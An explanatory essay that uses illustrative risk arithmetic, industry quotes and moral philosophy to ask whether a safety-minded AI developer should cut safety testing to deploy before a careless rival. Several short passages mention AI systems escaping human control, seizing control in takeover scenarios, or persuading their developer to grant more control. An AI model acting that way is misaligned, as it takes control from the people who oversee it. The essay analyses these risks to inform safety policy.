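# How a competitor's known deployment timeline changes the rational choice of a safety-conscious AI developer

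## The decision a safety-conscious developer faces

After training a new system, developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually test it, adjust its behaviour and build safeguards against misuse before deploying it. The time a developer spends on this work is its safety time. Deployment means releasing a system to the public or using it on a large scale inside the company, either of which makes its risks live. Longer safety time should make a system safer, but it also gives competitors a chance to deploy first. The worry is greatest for systems that might cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Economists study such situations as races, in which each participant gains by being early and all of them may lose if one is careless.

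Suppose a developer takes catastrophic risk seriously. It has a powerful new system that it could deploy today, but it plans twelve months of safety time first. It then learns that a rival will deploy a comparable system in six months. The rival is dismissive, meaning that it gives catastrophic risk little or no weight and will not slow down because of it. The careful developer's lead, meaning how much sooner it could deploy than the rival, is therefore six months, which is half its planned safety time.

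The developer has three main choices. It can cut its safety time to a little under six months and deploy just before the rival. It can keep its schedule and deploy second, at month twelve. Or it can choose not to deploy, while continuing its safety research and sharing what it learns. This last choice rules out heavy internal use as well as public release, because a system that runs much of a company's research can do harm even with no outside customers.

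Dates in between are less attractive. A developer that deploys at month nine gives up three months of safety work and still comes second. It earns some revenue sooner, and a close second may keep more customers than a distant one, but it loses whatever being first would have achieved. A developer that deploys at month two gives up almost four more months of safety work than it had to, if the rival's date is right. Knowing that date therefore makes the last days before month six stand out as a time to deploy.

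### Some terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A best response is a player's best choice given what the others do. If a bakery opens at seven, the best response of the bakery across the street may be to open at 6:45. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest. Where everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right alone, so driving on the left is an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The two bakers may both end up opening at four in the morning, tired and no richer, because each would lose customers by opening later than the other.

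Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would in order to act before a rival. A newspaper preempts when it prints a half-checked story tonight because another paper will print it tomorrow. Deploying just before month six would also be preemption. Racing is a broader term for developing or deploying as fast as possible at the expense of time for safety work, whether or not the developer has a particular date in mind.

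Hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A system with a constant hazard of 1 percent a month has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in its first month and, if it doesn't, a 1 percent chance in the second. Over a year, the chance of disaster is about 11 percent, slightly less than twelve times 1 percent, because each month's 1 percent applies only if no disaster has happened in the months before.

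Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, combine these ideas in a model of two firms. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm's best response is to continue whatever the other does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. If two such firms made a single, simultaneous choice, both stopping would be a Nash equilibrium, and so would both continuing.

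The six-month case differs from Fudenberg and Koh's model in two ways. In their model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, while the careful developer's risk begins at deployment. More importantly, a dismissive rival will not stop in return for anything. As long as the rival's date is fixed, the careful developer has no agreement to reach or signal to send, so it must look for the best response to a deployment it cannot prevent.

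### Three aims that a rational choice can serve

A developer's best response depends on what it is trying to achieve. At least three goals appear in arguments about AI races, and people tend to switch between them without noticing.

The simplest motive is profit. A developer that pursues only profit cares about a disaster only if it would destroy the developer's own revenue or bring lawsuits, and ignores the harm to everyone else. The financial reward for being ahead can be very large. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, as competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

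Another developer wants to win but also fears disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this position in a 2025 conversation on stage in Paris, transcribed in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026). "If we don't build fast enough, then authoritarian countries could win," he said, and if Anthropic built too fast, the risks of the technology itself could prevail. Such a developer prefers its own success to its rival's, and either to a catastrophe. How much extra risk of catastrophe it should accept in order to win depends on how much better or worse it considers each outcome than the others. It should accept a good deal if it regards the rival's victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, but very little if that victory would merely be a disappointment.

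The third aim is to minimize the total risk to everyone. The developer adds up the danger from every system, including its own, and gives no weight to who succeeds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives something close to this as the reason for founding Anthropic: a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. He adds that his strategy of setting an example for the industry does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also concedes a tension in this strategy, because a leading company sets a stronger example but also speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is closer to the second aim. A developer can reasonably hold both aims, but they require different calculations, so an argument that is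 sound for one may fail for the other.

The three aims can lead developers to different choices even when the facts are the same. In this example, the first company to deploy will take most of the customers. Six more months of work would make the careful developer's system much safer. The rival's system will be equally dangerous whether it is deployed first or second.

The developer that wants profit will probably deploy just before month six, unless it thinks a disaster is likely enough to threaten its own earnings. The developer that wants the lowest total risk will not deploy early, because that would leave the rival's risk unchanged and increase the risk from its own system. It should at least keep its schedule, and it may do better not to deploy at all, since even a well-tested system carries some danger. The developer that wants to win also needs to know who the rival is. It might keep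 its twelve-month schedule against a domestic competitor whose success it could accept, but it might shorten that schedule against a government that it expects to use AI to dominate other countries.

The case is different if the careful developer could prevent much of the rival's risk by deploying first. The rival might lose its customers and funding, or the careful developer's system might help defend against the rival's. A developer that wants the lowest total risk then has its own reason to hurry, and it has to compare the risk it would prevent with the risk it would add.

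### The question in 2026

Heads of leading AI companies have discussed a version of this problem in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he replied, "I think so," and added that it would take international collaboration.

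Hassabis also spoke there with Amodei, in a conversation for which the World Economic Forum published a machine-made transcript. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would require coordination. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one to two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines and wished the world had five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

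Sources disagree about who said "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer credits Amodei, as do Fudenberg and Koh, but the World Economic Forum's transcript and Gee's both attribute the words to Hassabis, in reply to the moderator's closing hope that progress would take everyone a little longer. The agreement between the two transcripts is fairly good evidence that Hassabis said them. The attribution matters somewhat because, at Davos, Hassabis endorsed a pause on the condition that everyone joined, while Amodei asked for a slower pace. By November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and arguing for a slowdown in the same passage.

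Transformer described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by continuing even if the other stops, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Hassabis's answer does not quite establish this, because the interviewer asked him to imagine a pause that everyone joined, not what he would do if everyone else paused and he were free to continue. Fudenberg and Koh take the Davos remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if, and only if, its rivals did, which is a coordination problem and easier to solve. Amodei's difficulty seems to be with only some of his rivals, those whose slowdown he could not enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

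Discussion of pacing AI development, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, continued after Davos. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, staff of rival AI companies jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, though they did not yet ask any company to slow down. In September Amodei publicly called for pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Homeland Security Newswire noted that President Trump had rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. By the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some training for safety reasons, and both acknowledged, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

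That loss depends on how long the leads are, and at the end of 2026 they are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on a broad index of abilities 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in early November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

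Other estimates of the Chinese lag are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading Chinese models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In May, a US government testing centre judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in the centre's private tests than in its maker's report.

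The estimates differ partly because testers measure different things. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but lagged in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, cites a gap of six to seven months between another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. A lag in cybersecurity may matter more for catastrophic risk than a lag in mathematics, since skill at breaking into computer systems can make a model dangerous.

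Leads among the American companies are harder to measure in months. Tom's Hardware gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on another broad index and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta between them. If the same order holds on the index that Raschka used, those three trail Anthropic by no more than Kimi does, which is about three months. This is a rough upper limit based on public releases. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer that spends a long time on safety before release will look further behind than it is.

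Twelve months of safety time would therefore outlast every lead in these estimates, over both American and Chinese competitors. The estimates measure ability, so they can't be used to tell which competitors are dismissive. Even when the lead is short, the careful developer's best choice depends heavily on how much of the rival's risk would disappear if the careful developer deployed first. This fraction, called the prevented share or k, could be anywhere from nothing to nearly all. The choice also depends heavily on what the developer would have done with months six to twelve. If early testing finds most of the faults, losing the later months matters little, but it matters more if the hardest problems come last. The rival's date may also be wrong. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. And a rival that learns of the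 careful developer's new plan may move its own date forward.

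## When deploying first lowers the total risk

If the careful developer wants only the lowest total risk, whether it should cut its safety time depends on how large each risk is. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured risks of this kind, and other numbers could reverse the answer.

### The running example

Say the developer's system would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it went out today, and every six months of safety time halves that chance. After t months of safety time the risk is

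0.4 × 2^(−t/6)

which comes to 20 percent at month six and 10 percent at month twelve. The rival's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Assume for now that the two risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then the chance that one system causes none, multiplied by the chance that the other causes none.

If the developer does not deploy, only the rival's system can cause a catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding one is 0.70. If the developer keeps its schedule and deploys second, that chance falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because the developer's system adds a 10 percent risk and, on the assumptions so far, does not reduce the risk from the rival's.

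If the developer cuts its safety time to six months, its own system causes no catastrophe with probability 0.8. Deploying first also removes the prevented share, k, of the rival's risk, which leaves 0.3 × (1 − k). The chance of no catastrophe is therefore

0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − k)) = 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3k)

| The careful developer's choice | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Cut safety time and deploy first, k = 0 | 0.56 |
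| Cut safety time and deploy first, k = 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Cut safety time and deploy first, k = 0.7 | 0.728 |
| Cut safety time and deploy first, k = 1 | 0.80 |
| Keep the schedule and deploy second | 0.63 |
| Do not deploy | 0.70 |

Cutting can be the best or the worst choice in the table, depending on k. It beats deploying second when 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3k) is more than 0.63, which happens when k is above about 0.29. It beats not deploying when the same expression is more than 0.70, which happens when k is above about 0.58.

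The gap between these two thresholds is easy to overlook. If k is 0.5, cutting is clearly better than the developer's original plan, but withdrawing is better still. A management team that discusses only whether to hurry or to keep the schedule will decide to hurry.

A developer that is unsure of k can use its average estimate, because the chance of no catastrophe rises linearly with k. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that chance is 0.68, the same as if k were 0.5.

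The assumption of independence matters more. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes in a footnote that AI developers all use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be dangerous, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, the careful developer's system would cause a catastrophe only in circumstances where the rival's would have caused one anyway. Deploying would then add nothing to the total risk, and the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.70 whether the careful developer withdraws, deploys second or deploys first with k = 0. Deploying first would be the safest option for any prevented share k above zero, and at k = 0.7 it would raise the chance to 0.77.

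The real case is presumably somewhere between independence and this extreme. Some dangers come from the technology and affect every developer, but others come from haste. If the careful developer skips a test and so misses a fault, we have no reason to expect the rival's system to have the same fault.

### The rushed system is the one to compare

The system that a careful developer can deploy before its rival carries a 20 percent risk, because its 10 percent version will not exist until month twelve. The developer may overlook this and compare 10 percent with the rival's 30 percent when it reasons that the world is better off if its own system comes first.

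The size of this mistake is easy to calculate. Write a for the risk of the developer's rushed system and r for the rival's. Cutting beats not deploying when (1 − a) × (1 − r + kr) is greater than 1 − r. Rearranging gives

k > [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

Each bracket is the odds of a catastrophe, which is the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The prevented share therefore has to exceed the odds for the rushed system divided by the odds for the rival's. In the example, this threshold is 0.25 divided by 0.43, or 0.58. A developer that wrongly used the 10 percent risk of its careful system would get a threshold of 0.26 and would rush in many cases where it should withdraw.

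If the rushed system is as dangerous as the rival's, deploying first must prevent all of the rival's risk to break even with withdrawing. If the rushed system is more dangerous, withdrawing is better whatever the value of k. With these numbers, the developer's own risk takes about two and a half months to fall to 30 percent, the same as the rival's. So if the rival deployed in two months rather than six, deploying first would be worse than withdrawing even if it prevented all of the rival's risk.

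*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the incentive to preempt a less careful rival the "saviour premium" and defines it as the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of deploying safely. The formula treats those chances as fixed. If rushing lowers the careful developer's chance from 0.9 to 0.8, as in the running example, its lead over the rival's 0.7 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which halves the premium.

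The rival's 30 percent risk is also a guess. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, and hard even to know what their unreleased models can do. If the rival's true risk were 20 percent, no value of k would make cutting safety time better than withdrawing for the careful developer. Developers on both sides of a race may also each believe that their own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

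### How one deployment could prevent another's harm

The prevented share would be close to 1 if the first system gave its owner the power to stop every later one. Writers on AI often call this a decisive advantage. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* gives an example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and each has only a 10 percent chance of making it safe. The first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones later. The chance of doom is about 89 percent with three developers and would be about 86 percent with only two.

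So the third developer adds less than three percentage points to the total risk, even though its system would probably kill everyone. It raises the total only in the 4 percent of cases where neither other developer builds anything. In the rest, at worst it replaces an equally dangerous developer. If a newcomer were noticeably safer than the others, its entry could lower the total risk, which is the basic argument for a careful company to join a race decided by one winner.

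In the running example, a developer with that kind of power should cut its safety time if its own risk stays at 20 percent, which is doubtful. A system able to stop every competing project in the world would need great abilities and wide permissions, and both would make a failure worse and perhaps more likely. If they raised the risk of the rushed system to 30 percent, even k = 1 would give only 0.70, no better than withdrawing.

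A less extreme possibility is that the first system helps defend against the rival's. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for protecting people against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. A first system might find and repair weaknesses in computer networks before the rival's system, or its users, could exploit them. These repairs offer some protection against an AI that breaks into computers, but much less against one that persuades its own developer to give it more control. Installing them also takes time, so if the careful developer deploys a week before the rival, few network operators will have done so by the time the rival's system arrives.

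The first company could also set a standard that others follow. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this also works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead.

This could plausibly influence even a dismissive rival, since it appeals to the rival's wish to hire good people and not to any fear of catastrophe. But it does little to justify cutting safety time. The careful developer would most like its rival to copy a long period of testing, which it has just given up itself. Six months is also a short time to change another company's habits through its hiring.

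Finally, the company that deploys first might take the market. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that if Anthropic dropped out, some competitors would welcome the news because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take most of the investment and many of the staff. (His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.) By the same reasoning, a careful company's success should weaken its rivals.

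A rival that will deploy a system in six months has probably already raised the money and hired the staff for it. Losing customers to a developer that deploys first might make the rival's next system smaller or later, but it would do less to prevent harm from the present one, unless that harm depends on how many people use it. Even if sales are poor, the rival may still run the system on a large scale inside the company.

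There is also some direct evidence that rivals deploy anyway. Anthropic's 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro did not stop Moonshot AI from releasing that model, and once anyone can download a model, no competitor can take it off the market. This suggests that a developer needs a specific reason to expect a high k. It doesn't prove that k would be low for a far more powerful system, which might change the world more in two months than present models do.

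Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* makes a similar point about careers. It argues that many firms have no fixed number of places and hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee adds to the workforce and displaces nobody. Someone who joins such a firm in a harmful industry therefore can't justify it by saying that another person would otherwise have taken the job. AI deployment looks more like hiring at these firms than like filling a single vacancy. Where there is room for both systems, k is close to zero, and if the careful developer rushes, there will be two risky systems instead of one.

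Karnofsky thinks too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so he rejects the idea that they all wish to slow down and race only because the others do. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a careful developer can't slow such rivals by withdrawing, but for the same reason it can't expect to stop them by deploying first.

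His position is consistent, because he is defending a careful company's decision to stay in the race, which doesn't require it to beat a particular rival to a particular date. In the 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast everyone moved, and careful companies could no longer carry out safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. These are reasons against withdrawing, and a company could accept all of them and still take its full twelve months.

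### A careful system that comes second

The figure of 0.63 for deploying second assumed that the careful system does nothing about the rival's risk. That is probably too pessimistic, since most of the defensive uses described above do not depend on being first. Suppose that the careful system, deployed at month twelve, averts half of the rival's 30 percent. The chance of no catastrophe becomes

0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765

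Waiting beats both withdrawing (0.70) and cutting at k = 0.7 (0.728). Cutting would now beat waiting only if k were above about 0.85. Waiting has become the better choice for most values of k because it gives the developer a safer system and still provides much of the protection.

The comparison therefore depends on how much more of the rival's risk the developer can prevent by deploying first rather than second. For waiting to be at least as good as cutting, a second system has to avert about 36 percent of the rival's risk if k = 0.7, and about 63 percent if k = 1. A developer that argues for haste because its system would help defend the world should say how much of that defence would be lost if the system were deployed six months later.

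*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a trade-off between releasing a more dangerous system than necessary by acting too quickly and leaving the world exposed to risks the system could have averted by waiting too long. In the six-month case, the world has no protection from the rival's system between months six and twelve. If most of the danger from that system falls in those months, the second system comes too late and the chance of no catastrophe drops back towards 0.63. If the danger builds up over several years, as people rely on the rival's system more and give it more authority, a six-month delay adds little risk.

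Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours offers some support for the slower picture. He imagines a period when AIs are roughly as capable as people and fairly simple measures are enough to get useful work from them. Even a few months of this could provide millions of person-years of safety research before much more powerful AI arrived. He also says that the side of good has usually won when it had 90 percent of the resources, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. That kind of defence depends more on how much of the world's AI careful developers control than on which company deployed first.

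A developer that withdraws can also lower the total risk by publishing its safety research. The figure of 0.70 assumes that this research has no effect on the rival. If it lowered the rival's risk from 30 to just over 27 percent, withdrawing would be as good as cutting with k = 0.7. If it lowered the risk to 20 percent, withdrawing would be as good as cutting with k = 1, which is the best case for cutting.

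A dismissive rival might adopt precautions that take little money or effort, though it will not adopt demanding ones. *Ten people on the inside* considers a company where the leaders care little about the danger and only about ten employees take it seriously. Those ten could still reduce the risk substantially on a minimal budget, especially if outsiders supplied research they could use. Responsible companies that lag behind an irresponsible one might therefore prioritize such research.

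A developer that rushes can also publish its safety research. The calculation favours withdrawing only if the developer does more of this research, or others take it more seriously, once it has stopped competing. Karnofsky would expect the opposite, because he argues that a company at the frontier can show that a safety measure is compatible with commercial success, and that this persuades others to adopt it.

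Sharing a safety technique can also increase the total risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a "risk compensation effect", in which a published technique makes a system just safe enough for a selfish developer to gamble on, though still too dangerous for everyone else. The dismissive rival was going to deploy anyway, so the technique can only make its system safer. But a third developer that had been holding back may now decide to deploy.

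### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

All of these calculations treat a catastrophe as equally bad whoever causes it. Many people would object that it is worse for the careful developer to rush and cause a disaster with its own system than to withdraw and fail to prevent one caused by its rival's. By rushing, the developer would itself have harmed people who never agreed to the risk.

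At k = 0.7, cutting lowers the total risk from 30 percent to 27.2 percent. The rival's part of the total falls from 30 points to about 7, but the developer's own part rises from zero to 20. If the developer regards causing a catastrophe as even 1.14 times as bad as failing to prevent one, the advantage of cutting disappears. At k = 1, the most favourable assumption about what cutting prevents, it disappears at 1.5 times. Anyone who gives real weight to the distinction between causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one will therefore reject cutting in this example.

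In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", the philosopher Bernard Williams describes two influential cases. In the first, George, a chemist in poor health with a family to support, is offered a job in chemical weapons research. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. In the second, a captain is about to have twenty innocent villagers shot and offers a visitor, Jim, the chance to shoot one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free.

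Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams was not sure that Jim should refuse. He objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious and leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". He connected this idea with integrity. A person whose choices depend entirely on what others would otherwise do can end up working for the things he most opposes.

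The careful developer has a weaker justification for deploying first than Jim has for shooting. Jim causes one death to prevent twenty, and the man he shoots would have died anyway. The developer, at best, creates a 20 percent risk to remove one of 30 percent. Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses, while the developer is guessing at k, and the villagers are begging Jim to accept. So someone could believe that Jim should shoot but that the developer should not rush.

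Williams himself discusses a serious objection, that a refusal like Jim's would be "self-indulgent squeamishness". If k were 1, withdrawing would raise everyone's chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 30 percent so that the developer's own system would not be the cause. Most of the people at risk would probably not care whose system it was. The objection is much weaker at k = 0.7, where withdrawing raises the risk by less than three percentage points, which is smaller than any plausible error in the estimates.

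Utilitarians may also appeal to precedent, the effect of one person's act on what others feel free to do. Williams thought this could make little difference in his examples, partly because George's decision was not public enough, but a leading AI company's decision is very public. If a company known for caution halves the time it spends on safety work because of a rival, other developers will find it easier to do the same, including some whose rivals are not dismissive of safety.

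Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that although most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, it is very difficult to dispute for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on their consequences. He separated it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes on his essay, summarises his example of the second claim. A hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fair share of the harm, equal to one whole lunch.

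*Marginal risk is BS* applies much the same reasoning to AI companies that judge themselves only by the risk they add to everyone else's. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by about 10 percent, though each can describe its own share as small. This is a good argument against a company that calls its risk negligible, but it doesn't settle the case of a careful developer with a high k, which can say that it is lowering the total risk.

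Glover was unconvinced by the common reply to "someone else will", which is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. He thought the answer depends on how one describes the act. The world would be more dangerous if every developer raced, but it might be safer if developers raced only against rivals who would never slow down, and only when this lowered the total risk. Karnofsky draws a similar distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview. He accepts that people should not litter, even if one wrapper makes no difference, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as they do refrained. He says AI is different because the companies he worries about do not think as he does and would not follow his example.

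The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, reached a similar view with more unease. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that the benefits of superintelligence, such as better medicine, do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification for any company to try is that someone else will do it anyway. He warns that people can easily abuse this argument, for instance when they mainly want to be involved. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely.

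Glover thought refusing could have effects beyond the act itself. Stafforini, in *Category Archives*, quotes his remark that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". An AI developer that declined to deploy might encourage employees elsewhere to object, or lawmakers to act. Karnofsky doubts this would happen in the politics of early 2026. He expects a company that paused alone to look deluded and to help its competitors raise money, though he accepts that a pause could be right in other circumstances.

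A developer that still wants to hurry could at least require the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, says in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He also says that anyone in a race should seriously try the alternatives and ask how bad it would really be if the opponent won. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, while ten times might be. In the running example, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 1.14 at k = 0.7 and 1.5 at k = 1.

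In the discussion below the essay, Saunders dropped the tenfold figure, which one reader thought would cripple a responsible developer. He suggested instead being 95 percent sure that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. Even under this weaker test, the careful developer would have to be nearly certain both that k is above 0.58 and that its rushed system carries a risk of only 20 percent. That risk depends on how much of the danger the first six months of safety work remove and how much they leave for the second six months.

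## How much risk the lost months would have removed

Nobody has measured how quickly safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic simple, the running example assumes that every six months of safety work halves the remaining risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) also assumes that each month removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. He tries a wide range of rates because he does not know the true one.

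Safety time has diminishing returns on such a curve, since the first six months remove 20 percentage points of risk and the next six remove 10. In the table below, the risk is always 20 percent in month six but falls at different rates after that. The figures use the example's initial assumption that a system deployed second does not reduce the risk from the rival's system.

| After month six, the risk halves every | Risk at month twelve | Chance of no catastrophe if the developer deploys second | Cutting beats deploying second if k is above |
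|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 0.665 | 0.44 |
| 6 months (running example) | 10% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 12 months | 14.1% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 24 months | 16.8% | 0.58 | 0.09 |

If the risk halves only every 24 months, the lost months would have removed about three points, and cutting beats the original schedule for almost any k. But the rushed system is as risky as before, so cutting still beats withdrawing only if k is above 0.58. For any lower k, slow progress is a reason to withdraw rather than to hurry.

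The rate matters more if a careful system that comes second would avert half of the rival's risk. If the risk at month twelve is 16.8 percent, waiting gives only about 0.71 instead of 0.765, which is less than the 0.728 from cutting with k = 0.7.

Progress in the first six months may also differ from the assumption. If the risk halves every 24 months from the start, the rushed system carries a risk of about 34 percent. That is more than the rival's 30 percent, so cutting is worse than withdrawing whatever the value of k. If the risk halves every three months from the start, the rushed system carries only 10 percent, and cutting beats withdrawing once k is above 0.26. A developer that wants to justify hurrying should therefore show that its first six months of safety work achieved a great deal, not just that the next six would achieve little.

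### Why early months may be worth more

Safety work probably progresses unevenly. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study, then a "safety windfall" once the actual system exists, because they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their research. In his model, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally very slow basic research. Researchers try the most promising measures first, so later ones tend to achieve less.

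The careful developer already has its system, so on Bostrom's schedule its first six months would include all of the most rapid stage, and the lost months would fall in the fairly fast year that follows. The lost months would remove less risk than the months before them, but more than the same amount of time a few years later. This schedule is an assumption, though, and a developer could easily run the quick tests first instead and leave the hardest questions until last.

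*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, also favours a late pause. By default, the company would stop increasing its AIs' general abilities once they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy enough to do that research. Pausing at this point, rather than earlier, would give the company more help from its AIs. Making them even more capable would probably not speed up the work, because people would still have to understand the AIs' research before relying on it.

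Bostrom's paper has a reputation for favouring haste. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes its position as accelerationist and abhorrent. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who will die of age and disease if superintelligence never arrives, and asks how long they should wait for it to become safer. In his simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it.

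With the running example's numbers, that model gives a best delay of about 27 months, by which time the risk has fallen to 1.7 percent. If the risk halves only every 24 months, the best delay is a little over five years. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, a developer with these numbers and no rival should take more than its planned twelve months, and only a rival could give it a reason to stop at six.

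### Estimates of what time buys

Several people have roughly estimated how much extra time reduces risk, mostly the risk of takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described five scenarios. He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent in the best scenario, where international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent in the worst, where hardly anyone makes an effort. In the three scenarios between them, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company does what it can.

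In early 2026, Greenblatt made a guess closer to the six-month case. He thought that if Anthropic had a three-month lead, the risk of takeover would be high, perhaps 20 percent, even on assumptions favourable to the company. He thought a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would make the risk substantially lower, though he did not expect anyone to have one. If "substantially lower" means half, the risk halves with a little over two years of extra lead, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

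Greenblatt's figures suggest that a few months of serious effort might remove more percentage points of risk than the following ten years would. But his scenarios also differ in political support and in the resources devoted to safety, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He gives no figure, so his claim is consistent with the running example's rate, which would remove three quarters of the risk in a year, but also with some much slower rates.

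Amodei also has in mind a coordinated slowdown, in which companies gain time without giving up their commercial advantage. The careful developer in the six-month case has no such arrangement. As the head of a leading company, Amodei would benefit from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, but he may still be right about the value of time.

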